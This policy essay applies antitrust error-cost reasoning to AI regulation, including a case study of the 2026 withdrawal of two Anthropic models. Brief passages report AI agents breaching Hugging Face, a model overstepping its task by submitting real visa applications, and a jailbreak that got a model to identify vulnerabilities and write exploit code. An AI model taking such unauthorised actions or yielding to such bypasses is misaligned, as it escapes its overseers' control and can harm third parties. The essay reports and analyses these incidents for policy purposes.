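Hovenkamp (2022) gives a more hostile explanation in *Antitrust Error Costs*. Hovenkamp accepts that anyone acting on imperfect information should consider the cost of being wrong, but objects to the bias against enforcement and traces it to the economists George Stigler and Milton Friedman. Mainly in the 1940s and 1950s, they tried to replace theories of imperfect competition with models in which competition nearly always prevailed unless government interfered. By 1984, when Easterbrook wrote, economists who studied industries were already abandoning those models because models of imperfect competition were easier to test and more useful for policy.

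Hovenkamp concludes that the error-cost framework survives mainly through rent seeking, or spending money to obtain favourable rules instead of making better products. Firms with high profit margins gain from weak enforcement, so they have reason to promote arguments for it.

The point about economics is more useful because it concerns whether the assumptions are true. An argument can be correct even if a company profits from it, but a regulator who knows who profits should check the evidence more carefully. This comes up often in AI policy. A developer that publishes its weights gains if officials believe that misuse is rare, while one that sells a hosted model with expensive safeguards may gain if they believe that misuse is common.

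Some scholars who share Easterbrook's caution have dropped part of his argument. Thomas Lambert, in a paper sent to the House Judiciary Committee, keeps the aim of minimising error and decision costs but finds it "questionable" that false convictions are systematically worse than false acquittals. Lambert would still require authorities to pass several tests before intervening, such as showing that no other body of law could address the harm with less distortion. In *The “Crisis” of Antitrust Economics*, Padilla (2024) considers it unsettled whether enforcement has been too lenient. Even if it has, Padilla finds only mixed evidence that greater reliance on economics was the cause.

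### The benefits of accuracy

One criticism of the error-cost framework is that its name may lead an analyst to look only for the costs of errors and forget the benefits of correct decisions. *Antitrust's Democracy Deficit* (First and Waller 2013) warns, in a passage Baker quotes, that ignoring these benefits "inevitably" leads to too little enforcement. It connects this to a wider complaint that antitrust has become a technical subject run by experts, and that this has come to support an extreme laissez-faire approach.

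A complete calculation avoids a bias towards underenforcement. If blocking a dangerous model prevents $10 billion of harm, the analyst can record that amount as a benefit of blocking the model or as a cost of allowing it, but recording both would count the same harm twice. Baker notes that minimising total social costs is equivalent to maximising total social benefits.

An analysis becomes biased towards underenforcement when it counts only decided cases. Madisonian's *Error Costs vs Accuracy Benefits*, a short blog post, points out that an authority can make fewer mistakes either by taking more care or by making fewer decisions. More careful procedures may also lead to fewer decisions, because each decision takes longer. Manne (2021) quotes the legal scholar Ramsi Woodcock, who argues that this happened in American antitrust. From the 1970s the Supreme Court replaced many per se rules with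 the rule of reason, which made cases more expensive just as enforcement budgets were tightening.

Suppose an AI regulator has 1,000 staff-days to review 100 models, 20 of them dangerous. A quick review takes 10 staff-days and is wrong 20 per cent of the time, while a full review takes 50 and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Unreviewed models go on sale.

| | Quick reviews | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|
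| Models reviewed | 100 | 20 |
| Errors among reviewed models | 20 | 1 |
| Dangerous models released without review | 0 | 16 |
| Total false acquittals | 4 | 16.2 |
| Total false convictions | 16 | 0.8 |

Quick reviews have a lower error cost than full reviews whenever R is above about 1.2, if the count includes models the regulator never reviews. Full reviews look much better if the count includes only the regulator's decisions.

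The direction of this bias depends on the default. If the law instead kept unreviewed models off the market, full reviews would produce 64.8 false convictions, most of them harmless models that were never reviewed. Quick reviews would then be better unless R was above about 12.8. First and Waller's warning therefore applies to antitrust, where conduct is usually lawful until someone challenges it. Under a scheme that requires approval before release, the same mistake would lead to too much restriction.

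### Harms that are hard to measure

Economists usually judge a merger by its effect on prices, partly because prices are easy to collect. In slides for the American Antitrust Institute (2018), John Kwoka looked at other effects. Studies covering 182 mergers had used 14 measures of quality, such as how often airlines flew a route or how many hospital patients died. Quality fell on 12 of the measures, improved on one and did not change significantly on the other. The average decline was 4.2 per cent.

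This tally gives every measure the same weight, whether it comes from one merger or many, and airlines and hospitals may not be typical. It is still a good reason not to assume that unmeasured effects are zero, which is what an analyst does in practice by leaving them out of the sum.

The analysis can leave out unmeasured benefits as well as unmeasured harms, so the framework doesn't inherently favor underenforcement or overenforcement here. It undercounts whichever effects are harder to put in dollars, and with AI those could be the benefits or the harms. A regulator may have good figures for what businesses would pay for a model but none for the damage if people stopped trusting recorded evidence. Another might have detailed estimates of fraud losses but no way to value the research a model would speed up.

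### Permissive rulings and the evidence for the next case

A permissive rule can also reduce the evidence that might later overturn it. Since *Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, an antitrust plaintiff has had to allege facts that plausibly suggest a violation before getting access to the defendant's documents. If the only proof is in those documents, the court dismisses the case. The next plaintiff then has no trial record to cite, and a judge may take the lack of proven cases as a sign that the practice is harmless.

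Baker describes something similar in research on predatory pricing. A literature survey acknowledged four studies with evidence consistent with predation but set three aside, partly because nobody knew whether the price wars would be unlawful under modern standards. Conduct can do harm without breaking the current rule, so someone who excludes cases for that reason will find little evidence that the rule is too weak.

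The same problem could affect estimates for AI. The earlier calculation from 30 released models found a base rate above about 9.5 per cent hard to believe, but it assumed that serious harm always comes to light. If investigators would trace only a fifth of serious harms back to a model, the same clean record would be compatible with a base rate as high as 47 per cent. If a government allows models without requiring incident reports, even a long clean record may be very weak evidence that the base rate is low.

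Easterbrook observed that bans also suppress evidence. Permitted conduct can at least be studied if someone collects the data, and mergers are the best example.

### Studies of completed mergers

In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, Kwoka combined published studies of 49 deals, 42 of them mergers, and concluded that American authorities had become too lenient. Among mergers that the authorities allowed on conditions, prices rose by an average of 7.05 per cent where the firms had to sell part of the business, and by 16.03 per cent where they only had to promise to behave in certain ways. If those figures were reliable, the authorities would have been approving many harmful mergers in the belief that the conditions would prevent the harm.

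Vita (2018), in *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, argues that the data can't support Kwoka's conclusions. Vita wrote in a personal capacity but has ties to the FTC, one of the agencies Kwoka criticised. The averages came from six deals with sales of assets and four with promises about conduct, and Kwoka later conceded that three cases did not belong in the sample. Removing one of them lowered the 7 per cent figure to 5.6 per cent. Kwoka also gave precise and imprecise studies equal weight and reported no standard errors, which would show how far each average might be from the truth. Kwoka replied that the usual weighting method was not feasible for studies like these, and Vita answered by quoting the textbook Kwoka had relied on, which recommends that method.

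Kwoka and Vita also disagreed about whether enforcement had weakened over time. Kwoka found that the authorities cleared a larger share of deals in the 2000s than in the 1980s, but his count left out deals they had cleared without a public explanation. When Vita included these, the share was 50 per cent in both decades.

Vita makes the stronger statistical argument, because ten deals are too few to establish how well merger conditions work in general. But such a small sample can't show that the conditions worked either, so the exchange leaves open whether the authorities' conditions were effective.

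A newer study, *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023), avoids some of these problems by examining a comprehensive set of mergers among American makers of packaged consumer goods, whether or not they had attracted attention. It covered 47 large deals in 129 product markets between 2006 and 2017, according to the Kogod School of Business, where Stillerman teaches. The average effect on prices was between a fall of 0.6 per cent and a rise of 1 per cent, depending on the method.

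The effects varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of between 4 and 7.5 percentage points. If they followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 6 points, about one merger in five would raise prices by more than 5 per cent, and about as many would cut them by more than 5 per cent. An authority that could tell these groups apart would do much better than one that treated all mergers alike.

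Bhattacharya and colleagues then estimated that the authorities behaved as if they challenged mergers that they expected to raise prices by more than 4.8 to 6.3 per cent. In an earlier version, they had estimated the threshold at 8 to 9 per cent, so the result depends a good deal on how they model enforcement. They found that a stricter policy would lower prices and stop more harmful mergers while blocking very few that would have cut prices. It would also place a much greater burden on the agencies.

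This is the strongest evidence here that enforcement was too weak, but it doesn't quite prove underenforcement, because the definition includes administrative costs. If stricter enforcement saved consumers $500 million a year and wrongly blocked mergers worth $20 million, it would be worth doing if the extra cases cost $100 million, but not if they cost $600 million. The result also comes from packaged goods and might not hold for other industries, let alone AI.

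Kwoka (2026) also argues that because bad mergers are hard to undo, authorities should err towards blocking mergers beforehand, with stronger presumptions and less trust in promises about conduct. This argument doesn't depend on average price effects. For AI, it applies much better to published weights, which a developer can't recall, than to a hosted model.

### Innovation and blocked mergers

Supporters of the permissive presumption have a historical argument. In *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, Manne and Wright (2010) describe a recurring pattern in which a firm tries something new, economists explain it as an attempt at monopoly, and courts react with similar hostility. Later research almost always finds benefits that the early accounts missed, but the law only occasionally changes to reflect them. Manne and Wright therefore propose simple rules to protect some kinds of conduct,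 including, as Baker notes, the introduction of new products.

This is a serious warning for AI regulators, who will also meet practices they don't understand. But the pattern depends on where the history stops, and by Hovenkamp's account, economists later became more worried about market power. The history is also about business practices, where the first explanation was often wrong because nobody had looked for efficiencies. By contrast, when an AI model finds security flaws that its predecessors could not, the same ability creates both the danger and the benefit, and both may be obvious from the start.

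Recent blocked mergers provide more direct evidence. *False Positives, Real Casualties*, an article on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, begins with JetBlue's attempt to buy Spirit Airlines. The American authorities opposed the deal partly to preserve Spirit as a low-cost "maverick". The deal failed, and Spirit went bankrupt and has since left the market. The article argues that several recent interventions in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom destroyed value and often jobs, with no clear gain for competition. It also argues that critics of the error-cost approach have offered little quantitative evidence.

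The Spirit case shows that a company doesn't always find a good alternative after a court blocks its plans, which is a problem for Devlin and Jacobs' argument about second-best choices. The harm done by the decision is harder to measure. Spirit would also have stopped competing independently if JetBlue had bought it, so the harm depends on what JetBlue would have done with Spirit's planes, routes and staff, compared with what happened to them after the bankruptcy. A fair assessment of the decision also depends on how likely the bankruptcy looked when the court ruled. Examples of interventions that ended badly don't show how often interventions end badly, just as examples of price rises don't show how often mergers are harmful.

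### Tangible and speculative harms from AI

ICLE takes a similar position on AI. Besides recommending strategic forbearance, it has called on governments to regulate tangible harms rather than speculative ones. Its blog article also criticises agencies for blocking mergers on "inherently conjectural theories of potential future harm". But any decision made before a merger or a model's release depends on a prediction, so rejecting all conjecture would mean abandoning advance review.

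If "tangible" means that the harm must already have happened, the regulator has in effect set the probability of every unprecedented harm at zero. If it means that someone must show how the harm would happen and produce evidence for the main steps, the demand is reasonable and resembles Easterbrook's complaint about existence theorems. A laboratory study in which a model helped novices with a difficult step towards a weapon would meet that second demand, even if no one had yet built the weapon.

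The distinction can also be applied to harms but not to benefits. ICLE's objection to treating AI as inherently dangerous relies on unforeseen benefits, which are speculative too. Suppose a restriction would cost $2 billion in ordinary lost benefits and prevent familiar crimes with an expected cost of $1 billion. It would also remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a new kind of attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, which adds $5 billion to its expected benefit. A regulator should allow the model if it counts only the familiar harms, but restrict it if it also counts the attack. Now suppose the restriction would also give up a 1 per cent chance of a discovery worth $500 billion. That adds $5 billion to its expected cost, so allowing the model is better again. Counting speculative harms and benefits in the same way doesn't always favour restriction, but it stops the result from depending on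 which effects are labelled speculative.

Other assumptions from antitrust could enter an AI policy in similar ways.

| Assumption in antitrust | Version for AI | Effect on the calculation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad precedents last longer than monopolies | A mistaken AI rule will be permanent | Raises the cost of a false conviction | The rule expires unless legislators renew it |
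| Rivals manipulate enforcement | Leading developers exaggerate dangers to burden smaller rivals | Lowers the probability of danger | Testers with no stake in the outcome reproduce the result |
| Courts can't recognise harmful exclusion | Tests can't identify dangerous models | Makes test results irrelevant | Test scores predict what people can do with a model |
| Competition corrects mistakes | Defenders will adapt to any new threat | Lowers the cost of a false acquittal | Repairs take longer than attacks |

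Any of these assumptions may be true in a particular case. For example, leading developers have an interest in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That justifies giving less weight to their unsupported statements while still accepting a test result that others can reproduce.

### Regulators' bias towards caution

An official who wants to avoid blame also has a reason to restrict too much, because a catastrophe is much easier to see than the lost benefits of a model that never went on sale.

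Suppose a false acquittal harms society five times as much as a false conviction, so the correct threshold is 16.7 per cent. Suppose the official has an 80 per cent chance of being blamed for a false acquittal and a 5 per cent chance of being blamed for a false conviction, and that the blame is proportional to the harm. The official's expected blame is then 80 times as great for a false acquittal, so R is 80 for the official and the threshold falls to 1.2 per cent. The official would restrict a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, even though releasing it would be better for society.

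Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be among AI regulators, and it won't apply equally to every decision. Delaying an unreleased model disappoints people who have never used it, while withdrawing a popular one brings immediate complaints from customers and the developer. The same officials might therefore be too quick to delay new models and too slow to withdraw those already in use.

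Ambition can encourage intervention too. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Capture in Enforcement* (2016) observes that enforcers can win favour by bringing cases, and that a "crusading prosecutor" may go on to higher office. The National Association of Attorneys General is nicknamed the "National Association of Aspiring Governors". Industries are also often divided, and some firms press the government to pursue a competitor. This partly supports Easterbrook's suspicion of complaints from rivals, but it doesn't show that enforcers act on such complaints more often than they give in to powerful defendants.

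Leaving permissive assumptions in the analysis to offset cautious officials would be a mistake, because no one knows the size of either bias and they would cancel out only by luck. Officials might also be too reluctant to act, as the doctors in the tuberculosis study were, judging by the calculated thresholds.

### Checks before a decision

These checks can expose a bias in either direction.

1. *Reverse the default.* Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous and the law requires 75 per cent certainty to change the starting position. If the law starts by allowing the model, it stays on sale. If the law starts by restricting it, it stays off the market, because its chance of being harmless is only 60 per cent. The same evidence supports opposite results, so the default has decided the case. The regulator should then go back to R. If R is 5, the threshold is 16.7 per cent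 and the model should be restricted.
2. *Apply the same test to harms and benefits.* If a predicted attack counts only when someone can explain how it would happen, a predicted medical discovery needs an explanation too.
3. *Include the models nobody reviewed.* A low error rate among completed reviews may mean only that most models never got one.
4. *Replace missing figures with break-even values.* If the measured effects favour release by $300 million, ask whether the unmeasured harms could plausibly exceed that amount. If they favour restriction, ask the same about the unmeasured benefits.
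5. *Set R before seeing the case.* Officials should estimate the costs for a class of models before they know which developer is involved or how much publicity the decision will get. If they later change the estimate, they should identify the new evidence that justified it.
6. *Exchange the two sides' assumptions.* Recalculate the result using the developer's figures and then its critics' figures, changing one at a time. If only the estimate of how fast defenders can respond changes the decision, the regulator should investigate that before spending more on anything else.

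## Reviewing a presumption after it takes effect

Some rules will be wrong despite these checks, and the harm they do depends partly on how long they last. Easterbrook warned that condemned practices usually stay condemned, but his warning applies mainly to court precedents, which have no end date. A legislature can write an expiry date into a statute, or require an official to review it on a fixed date whether or not anyone has complained.

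### A 30-day hold and an indefinite ban

Courts already issue orders that expire automatically. When an American federal court issues an emergency order without notifying the other side, the order normally lasts at most 14 days unless the court finds good cause to extend it. An AI regulator could similarly delay a model's release for 30 days and test the model during that time.

Suppose a model is worth $5 million a day to the public for 600 days, until a better one replaces it. It has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would do $40 billion of harm. The test misclassifies 10 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones.

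| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the model at once | 5% × $40 billion | $2 billion |
| Ban it indefinitely | 600 days × $5 million | $3 billion |
| Hold it for 30 days, then ban it only if it fails the test | $0.15 billion for the delay + $0.4 billion for bans after a failed test + $0.2 billion for missed dangers | $0.75 billion |

The hold is the cheapest of the three when the probability of danger is between about 1.3 and 41 per cent. If a harmless model passes the test, the hold costs the public $150 million in lost benefits, a twentieth of what the ban would cost.

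Most of this advantage comes from the test. If officials learned nothing in the 30 days, the hold would have cost $150 million and they would face the same choice again. If they then renewed it every month out of habit, it would become the indefinite ban. The order should therefore end unless the regulator produces new evidence for extending it.

An expiry date can also cause a false acquittal. If the tests are unfinished when the hold expires on day 30, a dangerous model may go on sale. Publishing the model's weights would make that mistake permanent. Where a developer plans to publish them, a legislator could let the hold continue until the results arrive, but require the regulator to justify each extension to a court.

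Expiry dates can limit permissive rules too, though legislators often postpone them. The spaceflight law that ICLE recommends as a model originally delayed passenger safety rules only until 2012, and Congress has extended the delay several times.

### What current laws can reveal

Several AI laws already include ways to discover mistakes. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Review tool | Status | What it can reveal | What it misses |
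|---|---|---|---|
| EU reassessment of designated models | In force | False convictions, if circumstances have changed | Dangerous models outside the class |
| EU changes to the compute threshold | In force, with no fixed review date | A threshold that covers too many or too few models | Mistakes about individual models |
| California incident reports within 15 days | In force | False acquittals that have led to serious harm | False convictions and most near misses |
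| New York incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | The same errors, sooner | The same errors |
| Illinois annual audits | From 1 January 2028 | Developers that break their own safety rules | Safety rules that are too weak, and false convictions |

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider can request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model individually. The provider must wait six months after the designation and give new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission reassesses the model and upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission has to consider each request but doesn't have to reassess the model.

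Providers have an incentive to use this procedure, so it should reveal some false convictions. It works better for a model that has fallen behind the frontier than for one the Commission misjudged at the start. A provider who thinks officials misread the original test results has nothing new to offer and would have to go to court. Six months is also a long wait when a model may stay near the frontier for only a year. Providers whose models fall into the class through the compute presumption can contest this when they notify the Commission, but Article 52 gives them no later right to reassessment. They seem to need that right more, because a presumption based on compute is cruder than an individual decision.

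The American state laws rely on reports from developers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives 72 hours, starting when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

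The two laws define reportable incidents in the same way, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't make more incidents reportable. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer outside a test also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

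This definition excludes some alarming events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that other developers soon found similar incidents of their own that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

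Hoefer (2026) describes a milder case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The state definitions would probably not have covered it. Near misses like this are much more common than disasters, so a regulator would learn more about the base rate from them. A White House task force has since said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it is designing a process for doing so.

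Even a complete set of incident reports would reveal nothing about false convictions.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will add outside auditors, who will check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework and the state's disclosure rules. The auditors will see unredacted documents, and developers may not make the auditors' fee depend on the result. An audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, which would point to a possible false acquittal. But the auditors don't have to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a developer that promised very little and kept its promises could pass.

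Outsiders can make some of the same checks from public documents. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publishing. If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have broken the law, but the models could still be harmless.

### How compute thresholds age

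A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. The newest models on its list date from around mid-2025, so the actual total is now higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

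The American states' threshold of 10^26 faces the same problem a few years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run about two years later.

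The threshold can also become too narrow, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. California encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

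Over time, a threshold can both cover more safe models and miss more dangerous ones. Suppose it covers 20 models in its first year, four of them dangerous, and misses one other dangerous model. Three years later it covers 150, ten of them dangerous, and misses ten other dangerous ones. The share of covered models that are dangerous has fallen from 20 to 7 per cent, while the share of dangerous models it misses has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Raising the threshold would improve the first figure but worsen the second. Improving both would require another trigger, such as a capability test.

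A legislator could instead tie the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's median projection, 235 notable models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, but only 11 models released that year use more than a tenth of the largest model's compute, so the regulator's workload would stay manageable. However, a developer's duties for a model could then lapse just because other models had become stronger, as can happen under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

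Regulators may also struggle to tell which models are above the compute threshold. When developers don't disclose their training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a check on models with known compute, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an official relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, which makes such mistakes more likely.

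Governments differ in who can change the threshold. The European Commission must amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it is still 10^25 in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the law's coverage by regulation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Agencies in New York and Illinois must also propose any changes they consider necessary in annual reports, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

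### What a regulator should record

A regulator who wants to measure its own errors has to start with its first decision, because nobody can reliably reconstruct later what officials believed at the time. For each model, it should record:

- its estimates of the probability of danger and of R, with their ranges, before the decision;
- every test score, the cut-off, the number of attempts and the version of the test;
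- the restriction, its dates, and what would have happened if the regulator had done nothing;
- later incidents and near misses, how widely people used the model, and whether attackers could have used another one;
- any change to the decision, and whether new evidence or a new reading of old evidence led to it.

It should also keep shorter records of models it never reviewed and of releases that developers delayed or dropped.

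Researchers could then check whether the predictions were accurate. Suppose officials gave each of 30 models a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If they were right, there would be a 93 per cent chance that between one and six models would turn out to be dangerous. But if the true chance for each model was 20 per cent, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of a number in that range. With so few models, officials could underestimate the danger by half for years without being able to tell from the record.

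A second team could also re-examine a random sample of cases without knowing the original decisions. If it looked at 40 of 200 allowed models and would have restricted two, the best estimate would be ten mistakes among the 200, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 31. The review could miss mistakes if both teams relied on the same flawed tests.

To study false convictions, the regulator could randomly assign borderline cases to a 30-day or a 60-day hold. Comparing the results would help show what losses the second month causes and what harm it prevents.

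Merger researchers can compare prices before and after a deal, but no single number measures the harm and benefit from an AI model. Catastrophes are too rare to provide a useful count. A successful rule can also look unnecessary, because developers who add safeguards to comply with it will have few incidents.

Confidentiality makes these studies harder still, because the states' annual reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and outside researchers won't be able to match an incident to a model's test scores. Regulators should let vetted researchers see the underlying records in confidence. Combining records across states would also give researchers larger samples. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential reports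 between states.

### Uncertainty and lobbying

Rules that are easy to revise also have drawbacks. A developer planning a training run needs to know which duties will apply when the run ends, and may drop a useful project if it can't tell. Every review also gives companies another chance to weaken the rule. If a sound rule expires every two years and its supporters have a 90 per cent chance of winning each renewal, it has only a 66 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

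Leaving out review dates doesn't make a rule stable, though. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, the state published its next steps towards mandatory standards, before the law's definitions were due for their first review.

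The lobbying problem is a good reason to use expiry dates selectively. They suit a severe order against a single model, where a mistake might otherwise continue through inertia. For a light duty on a whole category, such as incident reporting, a scheduled review is safer because the duty stays in force unless someone makes a case for changing it. The EU's requirement for new reasons keeps some mistakes from being reconsidered, but it also stops a provider from repeating the same argument until officials give in. A legislator could reduce uncertainty by applying a new threshold only to training runs that begin at least six months after its announcement, except in emergencies.

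## Applying the method to the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release, then let them return less than three weeks later. Officials acted quickly and have published almost none of their evidence, so anyone applying the error-cost method to the case has to use wide ranges for their estimates.

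### From the executive order to the return of the models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary review for the most capable ones. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump worried this would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

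Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the review existed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials. On 12 June the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter arrived after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had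 lost access.

The letter relied on export controls. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

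Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, faced a milder restriction. On 26 June OpenAI released it to only about 20 government-approved companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company limited the release at the government's request and objects to making such a process "the long-term default". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

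Officials finished the voluntary review framework around the start of August but decided to show it only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 60 pages and withheld them all, including the seven-page framework. The exemptions the government claimed include one for classified information, but El-Mallawany told the court that the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified (*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026)).

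### The evidence each side disclosed

Amazon's report is the only specific evidence of danger known to the public, and most public information about the report comes from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

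Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The government's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, but officials gave several in interviews. One said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. The White House also said Anthropic had earlier given access to Mythos to an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had worked with the government on such access and had revoked it in this case without needing to be threatened. Another official said the model had to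 stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). An official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The results remain secret. The administration has since told its main testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

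The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic was willing to do on 12 June. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

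### Defining the restriction

The government formally restricted only foreigners, but it intended a complete withdrawal. When Amodei said the letter would force the models offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios. The harm to count is therefore the harm that a complete withdrawal prevented during those weeks, which excludes any attack that someone could have carried out just as well with GPT-5.5.

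Fable 5 and Mythos 5 need separate calculations. Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and its safety depended on Anthropic choosing its partners carefully, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was a weak reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The earlier dispute over foreign access was a better reason, but removing the doubtful customer would normally be enough. Withdrawing Mythos 5 also stopped people from using it to find and fix security flaws. The rest of the calculation is about Fable 5.

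### How likely was serious harm?

No one had a useful base rate for how often models like Fable are dangerous, and finding a narrow jailbreak adds little information. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only a few abilities. Suppose testers would find one within days in 95 per cent of dangerous models and 80 per cent of harmless ones. Finding one would then raise a 5 per cent probability of danger only to 5.9 per cent. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be much stronger evidence of danger. Anthropic says government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

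The government may have had better evidence than Amazon's report, so the table gives estimates of the probability of preventable harm in two cases, using invented inputs. In the first, officials knew nothing important beyond the report. In the second, their own tests had found a broad way around the safeguards.

| Assumption | Amazon's report only | Secret evidence of a broad bypass |
|---|---|---|
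| Someone would attempt a serious attack in those weeks and succeed with Mythos-level help | 30% | 30% |
| A bypass would let the attacker get that help from Fable | 5% | 50% |
| No other available model would have been good enough | 10% | 40% |
| Probability of preventable harm | 0.15% | 6% |

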